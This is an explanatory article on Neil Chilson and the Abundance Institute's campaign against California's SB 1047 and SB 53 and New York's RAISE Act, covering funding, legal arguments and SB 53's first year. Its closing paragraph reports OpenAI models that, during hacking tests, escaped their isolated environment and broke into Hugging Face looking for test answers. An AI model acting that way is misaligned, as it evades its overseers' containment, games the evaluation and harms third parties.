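# Neil Chilson and the Abundance Institute's campaign against state frontier AI laws

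## Who Neil Chilson is and what the dispute is about

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a Utah nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. Since 2024 he has opposed state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and he has argued that Congress should override the states on AI. The main bills in the dispute are California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Their sponsors think a developer should take precautions before its model contributes to a catastrophe. Chilson would rather governments punish specific misuses under existing laws.

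### From the FTC to AI policy

Chilson has a computer science degree from Harding University, according to a biography on the Senate Rules Committee's website. He worked as a lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. There he advised Maureen Ohlhausen, then the acting chairman, and afterwards served as chief technologist, working mostly on the economics of privacy and blockchain. *About Neil* (2025), the biography he gave the House for a hearing in April 2025, lists him as "chief technologist", while the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson* has "acting chief technologist". Chilson learned regulation inside an enforcement agency, and his case against SB 1047 depends on what an enforcer could do with a statute.

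From the FTC he went to Stand Together, the philanthropic network that the industrialist Charles Koch founded. Stand Together's speaker page, *Neil Chilson*, describes his job there as leading "tech policy and related grant-making". He then became a senior research fellow at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research center at Utah State University, and moved to the Abundance Institute when it began. Aspen Digital's *Neil Chilson* calls him a founding member.

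He also wrote a book, "Getting Out of Control: Emergent Leadership in a Complex World", and writes a newsletter called "Getting Out of Control". "Emergent" in the title refers to order that arises from many people's separate choices without anyone directing it. Markets and languages are the usual examples.

His position on AI law predates the frontier bills. In *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration*, given at a September 2023 hearing on AI and elections, Chilson (2023) asked the committee to rely on technology-neutral law, which applies in the same way whatever tool a person uses. His model was the FTC's standard for deceptive advertising, which prohibits ads that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment, however the ads were produced. The FTC had applied this standard from its first internet privacy case, in 1998,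 to a 2023 case about a business scheme that promised high earnings from AI-boosted online stores. Chilson conceded that the same standard would be unconstitutional for political ads. For those he pointed to defamation law and to the rules that companies such as Google had begun to set for advertisers.

Much of his testimony was about how hard it is to define AI. He described an imaginary ad manager, Sarah, who asks ChatGPT for slogans and runs her script through machine translation, while her colleagues shoot with cameras that detect faces automatically and use software to remove power lines from the sky. Nearly every step involves some kind of AI, so he argued that a duty to label AI content would put a label on every political ad, and viewers would learn nothing from it. He also told the senators to ask what a new tool lets a malicious person do that cheaper methods, such as a deceptive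 text message, do not.

The definitional objection is much weaker for frontier models, since the state bills single them out by the computing power or money used to train them, and few developers reach those thresholds. The comparison with cheaper methods still applies, but how frontier models compare is an empirical question, and the answer can change as they improve.

Chilson's writing from inside an institution is stronger evidence of his own views than of the institution's. His 2023 testimony came with a notice that the views in it were not necessarily those of his employer. In *Comment on Request for Information*, a submission on the federal government's AI Action Plan, Chilson and Smith (2025) wrote that they spoke for themselves and not necessarily for the Abundance Institute, although both gave their job titles there.

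### The Abundance Institute and its money

Chris Koopman founded the Abundance Institute and is its chief executive. He had helped launch the Center for Growth and Opportunity in 2018 and was its executive director, according to the center's *Christopher Koopman*. Chilson also came to the institute from that center. The institute's LinkedIn profile gives 2024 as its founding year. It has a small team, which the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* puts at 12 advisors, economists, policy analysts and communicators. They write, make videos, hold events and talk to officials at state capitols. In March 2025, before that article appeared, the university announced a partnership with the institute to work on policy for new technologies, starting with AI and energy.

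Koopman's model is the early World Wide Web, which he thinks flourished because governments mostly left it alone. An early version of the institute's website included the aim to "Shape public policies before emerging technologies go mainstream". The institute wants to act early to keep obstacles out of the way of those technologies. Supporters of frontier AI laws would agree about the timing, but they want to put safeguards in place.

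Most of the institute's money in 2024 seems to have come from one donor, Stand Together Trust. The trust's *2024 Form 990 Public Disclosure Copy* (2025), its annual tax return, filed under its legal name, The Seminar Network, Inc., lists a grant of $5,720,600 to the institute for general operating costs. Of more than 200 organizations on the list, only the VELA Education Fund, the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education and Khan Academy received more. Civic Intelligence's *Utah Nonprofit Organizations*, a directory of tax filings, puts the institute's 2024 revenue at $7,096,663. The grant equals about 81 percent of that, but the share is approximate because a donor and a recipient can record the same money at different times.

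The trust is part of the network where Chilson once worked on grants. Charles Koch's son Chase is on its board, and ProPublica's *Stand Together Trust* lists Charles Koch as a director up to the 2021 filing. The trust also owns nearly all of an investment partnership called Trust Ventures AI Fund, which gives it a modest financial interest in the AI business. That stake was about $6.3 million of the trust's $304 million in total assets at the end of 2024.

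The source of the remaining $1.4 million or so of the institute's 2024 revenue is unclear, as is its funding since then. US charities do not have to publish their donors' names, so these filings do not show whether AI companies are among them.

The institute's dependence on one donor is a reason to check its factual claims with some care, but it does not show that the donor wrote the arguments. Chilson was making the case for technology-neutral law in 2023, before the grant, though he was then at a center that also takes money from the trust ($395,318 in 2024). Under the trust's grant letters, recipients may not spend the money on lobbying or political purposes. This restriction is looser than it sounds, because US tax rules do not count nonpartisan research, or testimony that a committee requests in writing, as lobbying. The same list includes $400,000 for the RAND Corporation, whose researchers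 study catastrophic risks from AI, and $220,000 for the Center for Democracy & Technology, which opposed the 2025 proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing AI-specific laws.

### How one state can set rules for the whole country

A state can regulate products that companies offer to its residents, wherever those companies are based. For most goods, a manufacturer can make a separate version for a strict state, but a frontier AI developer trains a model once, at great expense, and serves the same model everywhere. If California requires a safety protocol, which is a written plan for testing a model and limiting its dangers, the developer can hardly follow it for Californian users only, because the testing takes place before anyone uses the model. The alternative is to withdraw from California, which has the largest economy of any state and is home to many of the developers.

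The Constitution sets only loose limits on what states can do to interstate commerce. In 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Courts would be more likely to strike down a law that favored local companies over out-of-state ones.

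Critics therefore make two complaints that are somewhat in tension. The first is that a single large state can in effect legislate for everybody. The second is that one company must obey many differing state laws at once, which critics call a "patchwork". The second complaint depends on how much the laws differ, because a company that meets the strictest of several similar laws may also meet the others.

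Federal preemption would deal with both complaints. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress can write preemption into a statute explicitly. Courts can also infer it where nobody could obey both laws, where the state law obstructs the federal one, or where Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for the states. Either way, preemption requires a federal law, so a failed bill has no preemptive effect, and a president cannot preempt state laws simply by announcing a policy. Congress could replace state rules with national ones or remove them without a replacement, and people who favor the first option often oppose the second.

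The argument also relies on a distinction between laws about AI and generally applicable laws, which cover AI along with everything else. Fraud, discrimination and negligence laws are generally applicable. Someone who uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners has committed fraud, and a company that fails to take reasonable care (the precautions a sensible firm would take in its position) may owe damages to the people it injures. SB 53 is specific to AI. It puts duties on certain developers because of the models they build, and a developer can violate it without hurting anyone.

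The distinction between general and AI-specific laws does not quite match the distinction between acting after harm and acting before it, though people tend to treat them as the same. Negligence law is general, but it works partly in advance because the prospect of a lawsuit makes companies careful. A legislature could also write an AI-specific law that applied only after an injury.

### The bills and the calendar

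SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against "critical harm", meaning large-scale harm measured in casualties or dollars of damage. The California legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first.

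New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, also requires the largest developers to have safety protocols and report incidents. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with the sponsors.

In order, with the federal events alongside:

- February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
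- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- March 14, 2025: Chilson and his colleague Josh Smith file their comment on the federal AI Action Plan.
- April 1, 2025: Chilson appears as a witness at a House hearing.
- May 22, 2025: The House passes a budget bill containing the moratorium, the proposal to bar states from enforcing AI-specific laws, at this point for ten years.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
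- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 11, 2025: President Donald Trump orders the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- January 1, 2027: The RAISE Act is due to take effect.

### Where the two sides start

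Chilson focuses on the person who does the harm. In his 2023 testimony, he praised the FTC for judging outcomes rather than methods, which he thinks keeps its standard useful as technology changes. He asked Congress to build on existing expertise instead of creating new regulatory regimes. This approach has considerable merit. Courts and agencies have long experience with fraud and negligence, and they rule on injuries that have already happened, while a legislature has to guess at future ones. Developers whose models do no damage have no paperwork to file, and a rule about fraud still applies when training methods change.

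The bills' supporters, including Wiener, Bores, and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both endorsed SB 1047, worry about models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Punishing a company after such an event would come too late for the victims. The threat of punishment might not deter the company very well either, since it cannot pay more than it owns and damages above that amount don't affect its decisions. Supporters add that developers know far more than anyone else about what their models can do, and that a state that doesn't question them until someone is hurt will learn of the danger too late to prevent the injury.

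The two positions are partly compatible. Supporters of the bills do not want to repeal fraud law, and someone who shares Chilson's outlook can accept that companies should test their models. They disagree about whether the threat of later liability already makes developers careful enough, and whether a legislature can write useful precautions against a kind of accident that has not yet happened.

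## SB 1047: how a prosecutor might use the law

Shortly before the final votes on SB 1047, Chilson asked in *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (2024) what an ambitious or hostile official could do with the bill. AI companies "red team" their models by having testers act as attackers and look for ways to misuse them. Chilson wanted people to do the same to AI bills. He thought this might matter even more than red teaming models, because engineers can usually fix a model quickly, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute.

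The final text, the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered versions fine-tuned (trained further) for over $10 million. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. An outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year, and a senior officer would sign a yearly statement for the state attorney general. No other official could sue over these duties. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), no existing model had yet reached the computing threshold.

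### Incentives and settlements

Chilson takes his method from public choice theory, the study of how officials' own incentives shape what governments do. Legislators get credit for passing a statute, which helps them win reelection, and they have little role after that. Enforcers get credit for winning cases, and a case against a famous defendant helps their careers more than one against an obscure defendant. They do not always need a court to agree with them, because they can move to another job before a case ends or get the company to settle.

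Settlements are central to his argument. Companies settle even when they think the law is on their side, because litigation is expensive. He writes that an overwhelming majority of consumer protection cases at the FTC, where he used to work, end in settlements, usually with a consent order that binds the company for twenty years. An enforcer can therefore win settlements with a doubtful reading of a statute, even if no judge has ever approved that reading.

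This is a good answer to people who say the courts would stop any overreach, but it is incomplete, because the amount a company will pay to settle depends partly on how both sides expect a court to rule. A developer that has spent over $100 million on one model can afford to fight a weak case, though it may still settle to avoid bad publicity.

Public choice theory also predicts the opposite failure, in which regulators serve the companies they regulate. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, made a complaint of this kind in Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047*, saying that industry lobbying had turned the bill from a watchdog into a lapdog. Chilson mentions an auditor who wants to keep a client happy, but both scenarios he works through involve a state that does too much.

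### The comparison with a consent order

Chilson thought SB 1047 looked like an FTC consent order for a whole industry. Like the bill, FTC orders on privacy and data security require internal processes, audits, record-keeping and incident reports, and have a broad legal standard behind them. He listed three differences. SB 1047 would apply from the start, whereas the FTC imposes an order only after accusing a company of breaking the law. The bill would bind every developer above the thresholds, not just one company. And California's Government Operations Agency could keep changing its guidance on how to comply, while an FTC order usually stays the same.

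The first two differences are real, but most safety rules share them. A building code binds builders whose buildings have never collapsed, and nobody takes it as an accusation. The comparison will persuade people who already think the law should impose duties only after someone has done wrong.

Chilson's point about changing guidance depends on how much force the guidance had. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a commentary supporting the bill, stresses that the guidance was not mandatory. Under the bill, developers had to "consider" it, along with federal guidance and industry best practices. But the section on the agency's powers let the guidance include more specific "requirements" under the developer's duties, which gives Chilson some support. The agency's rules for auditors were binding.

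Chilson cites the FTC's $5 billion settlement with Facebook to show what an enforcer can do with a consent order. In his account, a university researcher collected data from about 50 million Facebook profiles, apparently within Facebook's terms of service, then broke those terms by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Chilson says there is no evidence that this injured any user. But Facebook was already under a consent order, so the FTC could allege a range of procedural lapses, such as failing to vet outsiders who had access to data.

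The case shows how existing paperwork can help an enforcer after a scandal, but it is a poor guide to the penalties under SB 1047. The final bill allowed large civil penalties against developers only for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. If Chilson is right that nobody was hurt, a similar case would probably not have qualified. The bill also capped the penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A $5 billion penalty for a first violation would have required a model whose training compute cost at least $50 billion.

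### The faulty update

Chilson's first scenario takes place in 2030. A security company called MobHit sends out a faulty update that stops millions of Californian computers from starting, including computers at airlines and at the utility PG&E. The damage comes to $400 million, and a woman suffers severe kidney damage when her home dialysis machine fails. MobHit had checked the update with a small subcontractor's tool, which relied partly on Clod, a model made by Anthropomorphic. (The names are jokes about CrowdStrike, whose update had crashed computers around the world in July 2024, and about Anthropic, the developer of Claude.)

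The prosecutor wants a rich and famous defendant, so he goes after Anthropomorphic. Chilson thinks the bill might also apply to the subcontractor if it had fine-tuned Clod, but a small firm is unlikely to have spent the required $10 million. Below that amount, responsibility stayed with the original developer. The prosecutor would have to be the attorney general or someone on his staff.

He then has to argue that the outage was a critical harm, which the bill defined as any of the following:

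- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, if a human who did the same would have committed a serious enough crime;
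- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of "comparable severity".

Chilson's hypothetical prosecutor uses the last category and argues that $400 million is comparable to $500 million. The bill's wording lets him make that argument, but the gap would be wider than $100 million because the bill raised its dollar amounts with inflation from 2026. At 3 percent inflation a year, the $500 million threshold would reach about $580 million by 2030.

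The kind of harm is a bigger problem for the prosecutor than the amount. The $500 million threshold applied to cyberattacks and to conduct that resembled a crime, and a bad update is neither. Even a $5 billion outage would have to qualify under the last category. Chilson suggests that the outage might count as a cyberattack, but his scenario doesn't include an attack.

Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it, a principle called *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"). They also try to avoid readings that make another part of a statute pointless, and the $500 million threshold would have little effect if smaller losses regularly qualified. But the catch-all clause requires comparable severity and does not mention the kind of harm, and the bill also required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. These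 points would give the prosecutor an argument, but it would probably fail.

He would also have to connect the outage to Clod. The bill excluded harms from a model combined with other software unless the model "materially" contributed to what the other software did. Chilson says Clod arguably contributed to the whole system's failure. Mowshowitz takes "materially" to mean that the contribution must be large and the outcome must have depended on it. Clod did not write the faulty code, but it failed to notice the error. Whether that was enough would depend on how much MobHit relied on Clod.

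Chilson seems to have missed an easier route. The bill's penalty clause required a violation that harmed people or property, but the harm did not have to be a critical harm. Suppose Anthropomorphic had committed in its safety protocol to run a certain test of Clod's code reviews, and its staff skipped the test. The bill required developers to carry out their protocols as written, so if skipping the test let the faulty update through, the attorney general could seek a penalty for ordinary property damage without using the catch-all clause. Mowshowitz wrote in one of his summaries that fines would require a critical harm, which makes the bill look narrower than it was.

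If the prosecutor found no such lapse, the case would depend on whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Chilson expects the prosecutor to treat the disaster itself as the best evidence of carelessness. He accepts that SB 1047 did not impose strict liability, which would hold a developer responsible however careful it had been, but he predicts that in practice prosecutors would pursue developers "no matter the underlying facts". He also points out that an ordinary plaintiff must present a plausible case before demanding a company's documents. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would already have the developer's filings and could ask for the full protocol and audit reports.

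Supporters replied that reasonable care was a familiar standard. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin called it the most common standard in existing tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. The bill listed factors for a court to weigh, including the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A careful company could therefore use its paperwork in its defense. But the bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", and a jury that had just heard about a disaster might still find it hard to set the harm aside.

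For a model that cost $100 million to train, the penalty for a first violation would be at most $10 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, which would be the larger threat in settlement talks because the claimed losses in this scenario are $400 million. Much of that threat already exists under negligence law. The bill would have added the penalty, the documents and a public official with clear authority to sue.

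### An official who wants to stop AI

In Chilson's second scenario, nothing has gone wrong, but the leaders of the Government Operations Agency want to slow or stop the development of new models. Earlier versions of the bill would have made this easier because they required developers to certify a model's safety to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, before training. A hostile official could have claimed that training had to wait until the regulator accepted the certificate. The later text only required developers to "transmit" their protocols, which Chilson agrees makes that reading harder to defend.

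Chilson thinks officials would still have many options. They could pressure the few companies involved into waiting for approval. The attorney general could open an investigation as soon as a protocol arrived, demand more information and perhaps get an injunction to stop development in the meantime. The agency could issue guidance that reasonable care rules out open models, which anyone can download and run. It could also use its rules for auditors to restore requirements that the legislature had removed.

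The bill's final text did not require the state's approval before training or release. The agency could not sue, so its leaders would need the attorney general to do so, and the attorney general would need a judge to grant an injunction. Calvin wrote that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. An unfinished investigation would not normally be enough.

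The bill also required a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's rules and guidance. Two of the seats were for people from the AI industry and the open-source community. This is less protection than it seems. The governor would appoint five members, with the Senate's consent, and could remove them at will, so a governor determined to stop AI could get a majority.

Chilson was wrong to write that the board could redefine the thresholds "without clear limits". The statute set the $100 million and $10 million minimums, and the agency could change only the amount of computing power. A model had to exceed both the computing threshold and the dollar minimum, so officials could exempt some expensive models but could not extend the law to models below the dollar minimum. Mowshowitz thought this was among the most common misunderstandings of the bill. Informal pressure is the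 most plausible part of the scenario, because a company that needs the state's goodwill may comply with a request that no court would enforce.

### What Chilson conceded and what he predicted

Chilson described the amended bill as much less authoritarian than the original. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, along with its power to invent requirements that developers must meet before release. They also removed criminal penalties, fees on developers, and a rule that could have extended the bill to cheaper models with similar performance. He also thought the bill had become fairer about uses that a developer cannot control.

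Chilson took the amendments as evidence for his method, because supporters had dismissed many of the concerns they addressed as fanciful. This is reasonable, although sponsors also accept changes to win votes. Mowshowitz traces many of the August amendments to requests from Anthropic. He also reports, in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, that Anthropic then told Newsom the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs. Anthropic, a likely target of enforcement, was not very afraid of the bill, though OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

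Chilson predicted that SB 1047 would "certainly" cost tens of millions of dollars in compliance and auditing. He does not explain how he got the figure or say whether it was per company or for all companies combined. Mowshowitz expected an audit to cost less than $500,000, based partly on a prediction market that he admitted few people had traded in. $500,000 is half a percent of the cost of training the cheapest model the bill covered. The two estimates are hard to compare because Chilson's includes staff time and other compliance work.

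He also expected the bill to delay frontier models, probably by three to six months, while companies filed their paperwork. The bill's text does not support that explanation very well, because a developer could submit its first compliance statement up to 30 days after release. Developers had to write the protocol and test the model before release, which might have caused some delay, but many already did such testing. Mowshowitz expected a small slowdown at first.

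The veto left both forecasts untested. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz pointed out that shares in Nvidia and the large AI companies barely moved when the veto became likely or after it happened. This is evidence against claims that the bill would have crippled the industry, but we can infer little from it about Chilson's forecasts, because a few tens of millions of dollars would not noticeably move the share price of companies that size.

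Chilson and the bill's supporters mostly did not address each other's arguments, and there seems to be no record of a direct exchange over SB 1047 between him and a named supporter. His essay criticizes "very-online" boosters without naming any, and Mowshowitz's guide does not answer him by name. Dean Ball, another critic of the bill, did argue with Mowshowitz directly in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*.

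One plausible imagined case, like the faulty update, is enough to show that a law's text permits an abuse, and it gives the drafters something to fix. To show how likely the abuse is, Chilson would also need to know how often state attorneys general stretch similar laws, how often companies give in and how often judges stop them. His main real example is the Facebook settlement, which he himself calls unprecedented.

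People who red team software usually report a flaw so someone can fix it. The catch-all clause would have been easy to fix, for instance by deleting it or limiting it to attacks and crimes, but Chilson did not propose an amendment. He ended the essay by announcing a legislative red teaming program for AI policy and inviting people to join. It is unclear whether the program produced anything.

### The veto

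In September 2024 Chilson and four colleagues from the Abundance Institute signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. In a message of his own, Chilson added an argument that is not in the essay. He argued that companies would have to guess what a court would consider reasonable, so they would be safest copying everyone else, and a "monoculture" would replace experiments in AI safety.

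The bill did direct courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of its peers, which gives companies a reason to conform. But a protocol better than the others would also count in a developer's favor. The argument is also in some tension with the essay, because copying other companies offers little protection if prosecutors will pursue developers whatever the facts.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered whether a system was used in risky settings or for important decisions. He did not mention ambitious prosecutors, settlements or hostile officials.

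Newsom and Chilson both doubted that training cost was a good measure of danger and complained of a lack of evidence, but they drew very different conclusions. Chilson saw no proof that models above the threshold posed a special risk that tort and consumer protection law could not handle. Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act. He also wanted "severe consequences for bad actors", which suggests that he was not worried about overzealous enforcement.

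Mowshowitz did not believe the reasons Newsom gave for the veto. Newsom had earlier warned that the bill might have a chilling effect on the industry, and Mowshowitz found it hard to believe that Newsom then rejected it for covering too little. He suspected that Newsom vetoed it because of lobbying, presidential ambitions or a sincere fear of harming the industry. If he was right, the veto message does not reliably show what persuaded Newsom, but there is no sign that Chilson's scenarios did.

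## The RAISE Act and SB 53: predictions compared with the record

In 2025, while New York's legislature was considering the RAISE Act, Chilson signed a letter asking its leaders to reject the bill. The text is in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The eight other signatories were organizations, including the trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress and the think tanks R Street and TechFreedom. According to a note under the signatures, Chilson's job title was listed for identification only, so the letter does not state the Abundance Institute's position. By signing, he endorsed the letter's arguments, though someone else may have written them.

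### The letter and three versions of the bill

The signatories objected above all to regulating models before anyone had misused them. They criticized annual independent audits and warned that developers might need approval before releasing or significantly updating a model. They thought this would hurt new companies most, in a state with more than 2,000 AI startups. They also predicted that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models, and compared this to blaming a carmaker for every accident on the road. They thought fines based on a company's computing costs and headcount would penalize research, and that New York would become a national regulator in practice.

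They also objected to an exemption for EmpireAI, a computing project for the state's universities, and asked why any models should be exempt if models were inherently dangerous.

The letter is undated, but it must predate the June vote because the signatories addressed it to the legislature's leaders. The bill changed before that vote. It changed again afterwards, because a New York governor can negotiate amendments to a bill the legislature has already passed. Hochul first proposed replacing the whole text with SB 53's, according to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

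| Claim in the letter | Version the letter addressed | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law signed in December 2025, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audits | Required | Apparently dropped; developers review their own protocols yearly | No audit duty in the framework it shares with SB 53 |
| Approval before release | Signatories cite no section | No approval, but a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Neither approval nor a ban |
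| Liability for others' misuse | Broad, in the signatories' reading | Attorney general can sue over missing safeguards | Developers must publish a framework and follow it |
| Fines tied to computing costs | Yes, and to headcount | Fixed maximums of $10 million, then $30 million | Lower fines than in June |
| EmpireAI exemption | Yes | Some academic exceptions | Strictest duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
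| New York as national regulator | Yes, in the signatories' reading | Yes in practice, for models with a link to New York | Yes in practice, but with nearly the same duties as California |

The signatories were right about the audits, and they cited the section that required them. The requirement seems to have been removed by June. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib 2025), an essay published shortly after the vote, still mentions a critic's worry about a shortage of auditors, but the critic may have been working from the older text.

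Their warning about approval was much weaker, since they said only that the bill was "potentially" requiring it. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, the June bill barred a company from releasing a model if its own tests found an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The company would make that decision, but the attorney general could challenge it in court afterwards. A cautious developer might therefore have asked for the state's opinion first, as Chilson had predicted for SB 1047.

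The liability comparison with carmakers helps the bill's supporters more than its critics. A carmaker has to test its cars and can be liable for an unsafe design, but it does not pay for every accident. The June bill similarly required developers to take "appropriate" precautions against "unreasonable" risks of critical harm, which *Guide to the RAISE Act* defines as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Private citizens could not sue. The signatories would have had a better argument if they had focused on the bill's vague wording. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

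The change to fixed fines addressed the signatories' objection to fines that rise with computing costs. But Kevin Frazier, a critic of the bill whose arguments Salib summarizes, complained that the penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, a problem that fines tied to computing costs would reduce.

The June bill would have affected few of the 2,000 startups, because it applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for training. It would probably have covered Safe Superintelligence, which trains large models but has no revenue. The final law's strictest duties apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year, so they would not cover such a company. The EmpireAI exemption also matters less under the final law, since a university project is unlikely to earn that much. The signatories were right that a model's danger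 does not depend on who owns it. That is a reason to remove the exemption, but they treated it as evidence that the whole law was unnecessary.

New York's law will affect developers across the country for the same reasons that any large state's law would. But *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, which is sympathetic to the bill, raises the concern that the June bill might not apply to anything, because a clause limits its scope and the main developers are in California.

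The signatories also called the bill premature and said its proponents had not shown it would make AI safer. Bores told Transformer that companies had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and then released models without the proper checks. He wanted a minimum standard that a company would have to meet even under pressure from investors or competitors. His rationale is clear, but it does not prove that the bill's benefits would exceed its costs.

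The final RAISE Act copies much of SB 53, so a company that complies in California will have little extra to do. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, conclude that the heavy additional burden critics predicted has not appeared for frontier models. They also point out that the law creates an office that can add transparency requirements by regulation. Chilson had objected to a similar power in SB 1047. The letter's predictions about investment and product launches in New York are still untested because the law does not take effect until January 2027.

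### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and governs their use inside the company. It can choose its own methods but must then follow them. It must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change, according to the National Law Review.

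Before releasing a model, developers must publish a transparency report, and large developers must include their risk assessments in it. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

All frontier developers, large or not, must tell the same office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the incidents that count:

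- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceptively getting around its developer's controls, outside testing, in a way that significantly increases catastrophic risk.

SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047, and the legislature narrowed it further before passing it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the changes, which included dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. The state's technology department now recommends changes and the legislature decides on them. Officials therefore have no power to stretch the thresholds,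 which Chilson complained in 2024 that they might do under SB 1047.

Chilson and the Abundance Institute seem to have said little or nothing publicly about SB 53, though the law meets several of his objections to SB 1047. A prosecutor would need to show that a developer broke its own framework, made a false statement or failed to make a required filing. Arguing that the developer failed to take reasonable care would not be enough.

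*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, calls SB 53 a better first step than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047 and praises it for relying on disclosure rather than approval before release. But the think tank thought a fixed computing threshold would become outdated as training methods improved, and that quarterly summaries might become a formality when nothing had changed. It also worried about a patchwork of rules if many states adopted their own definitions. Its position shows that someone can prefer rules about demonstrated risks, as Chilson does, and still accept a frontier AI law.

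The concern about thresholds is well founded. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) includes a projection that the cost of training a frontier-scale model could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE combined a computing threshold with a $100 million cost threshold, so a powerful model could have fallen outside either law if it cost less than that to train. SB 53 avoids this problem by using the company's revenue instead of training cost, but its strictest rules don't cover small models from high-revenue companies or large models from low-revenue ones.

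Some people who want stronger regulation think SB 53 does too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law does not require developers to reduce the risks they find. A company can also lower its legal exposure by promising less in its own framework, which sets much of the standard it has to meet.

### The law's first year

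SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but most of the evidence about how it works is confidential. The Office of Emergency Services has a system for submitting incident reports and risk summaries. The public cannot get these through records requests, and the office will publish its first report on incidents in 2027, according to CalMatters (2025). Until then, nobody outside government can say how many incidents companies have reported. No measurements of compliance costs appear to have been published, and no developer is known to have delayed a release because of the law. Chilson's forecasts of cost and delay for SB 1047 cannot simply be applied to SB 53, because he assumed audits and heavier duties.

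Within weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation. It alleged in February that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law required so little. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

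A far more serious event followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models found an unknown flaw in the isolated environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They had apparently reasoned that the answers to their test might be there. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

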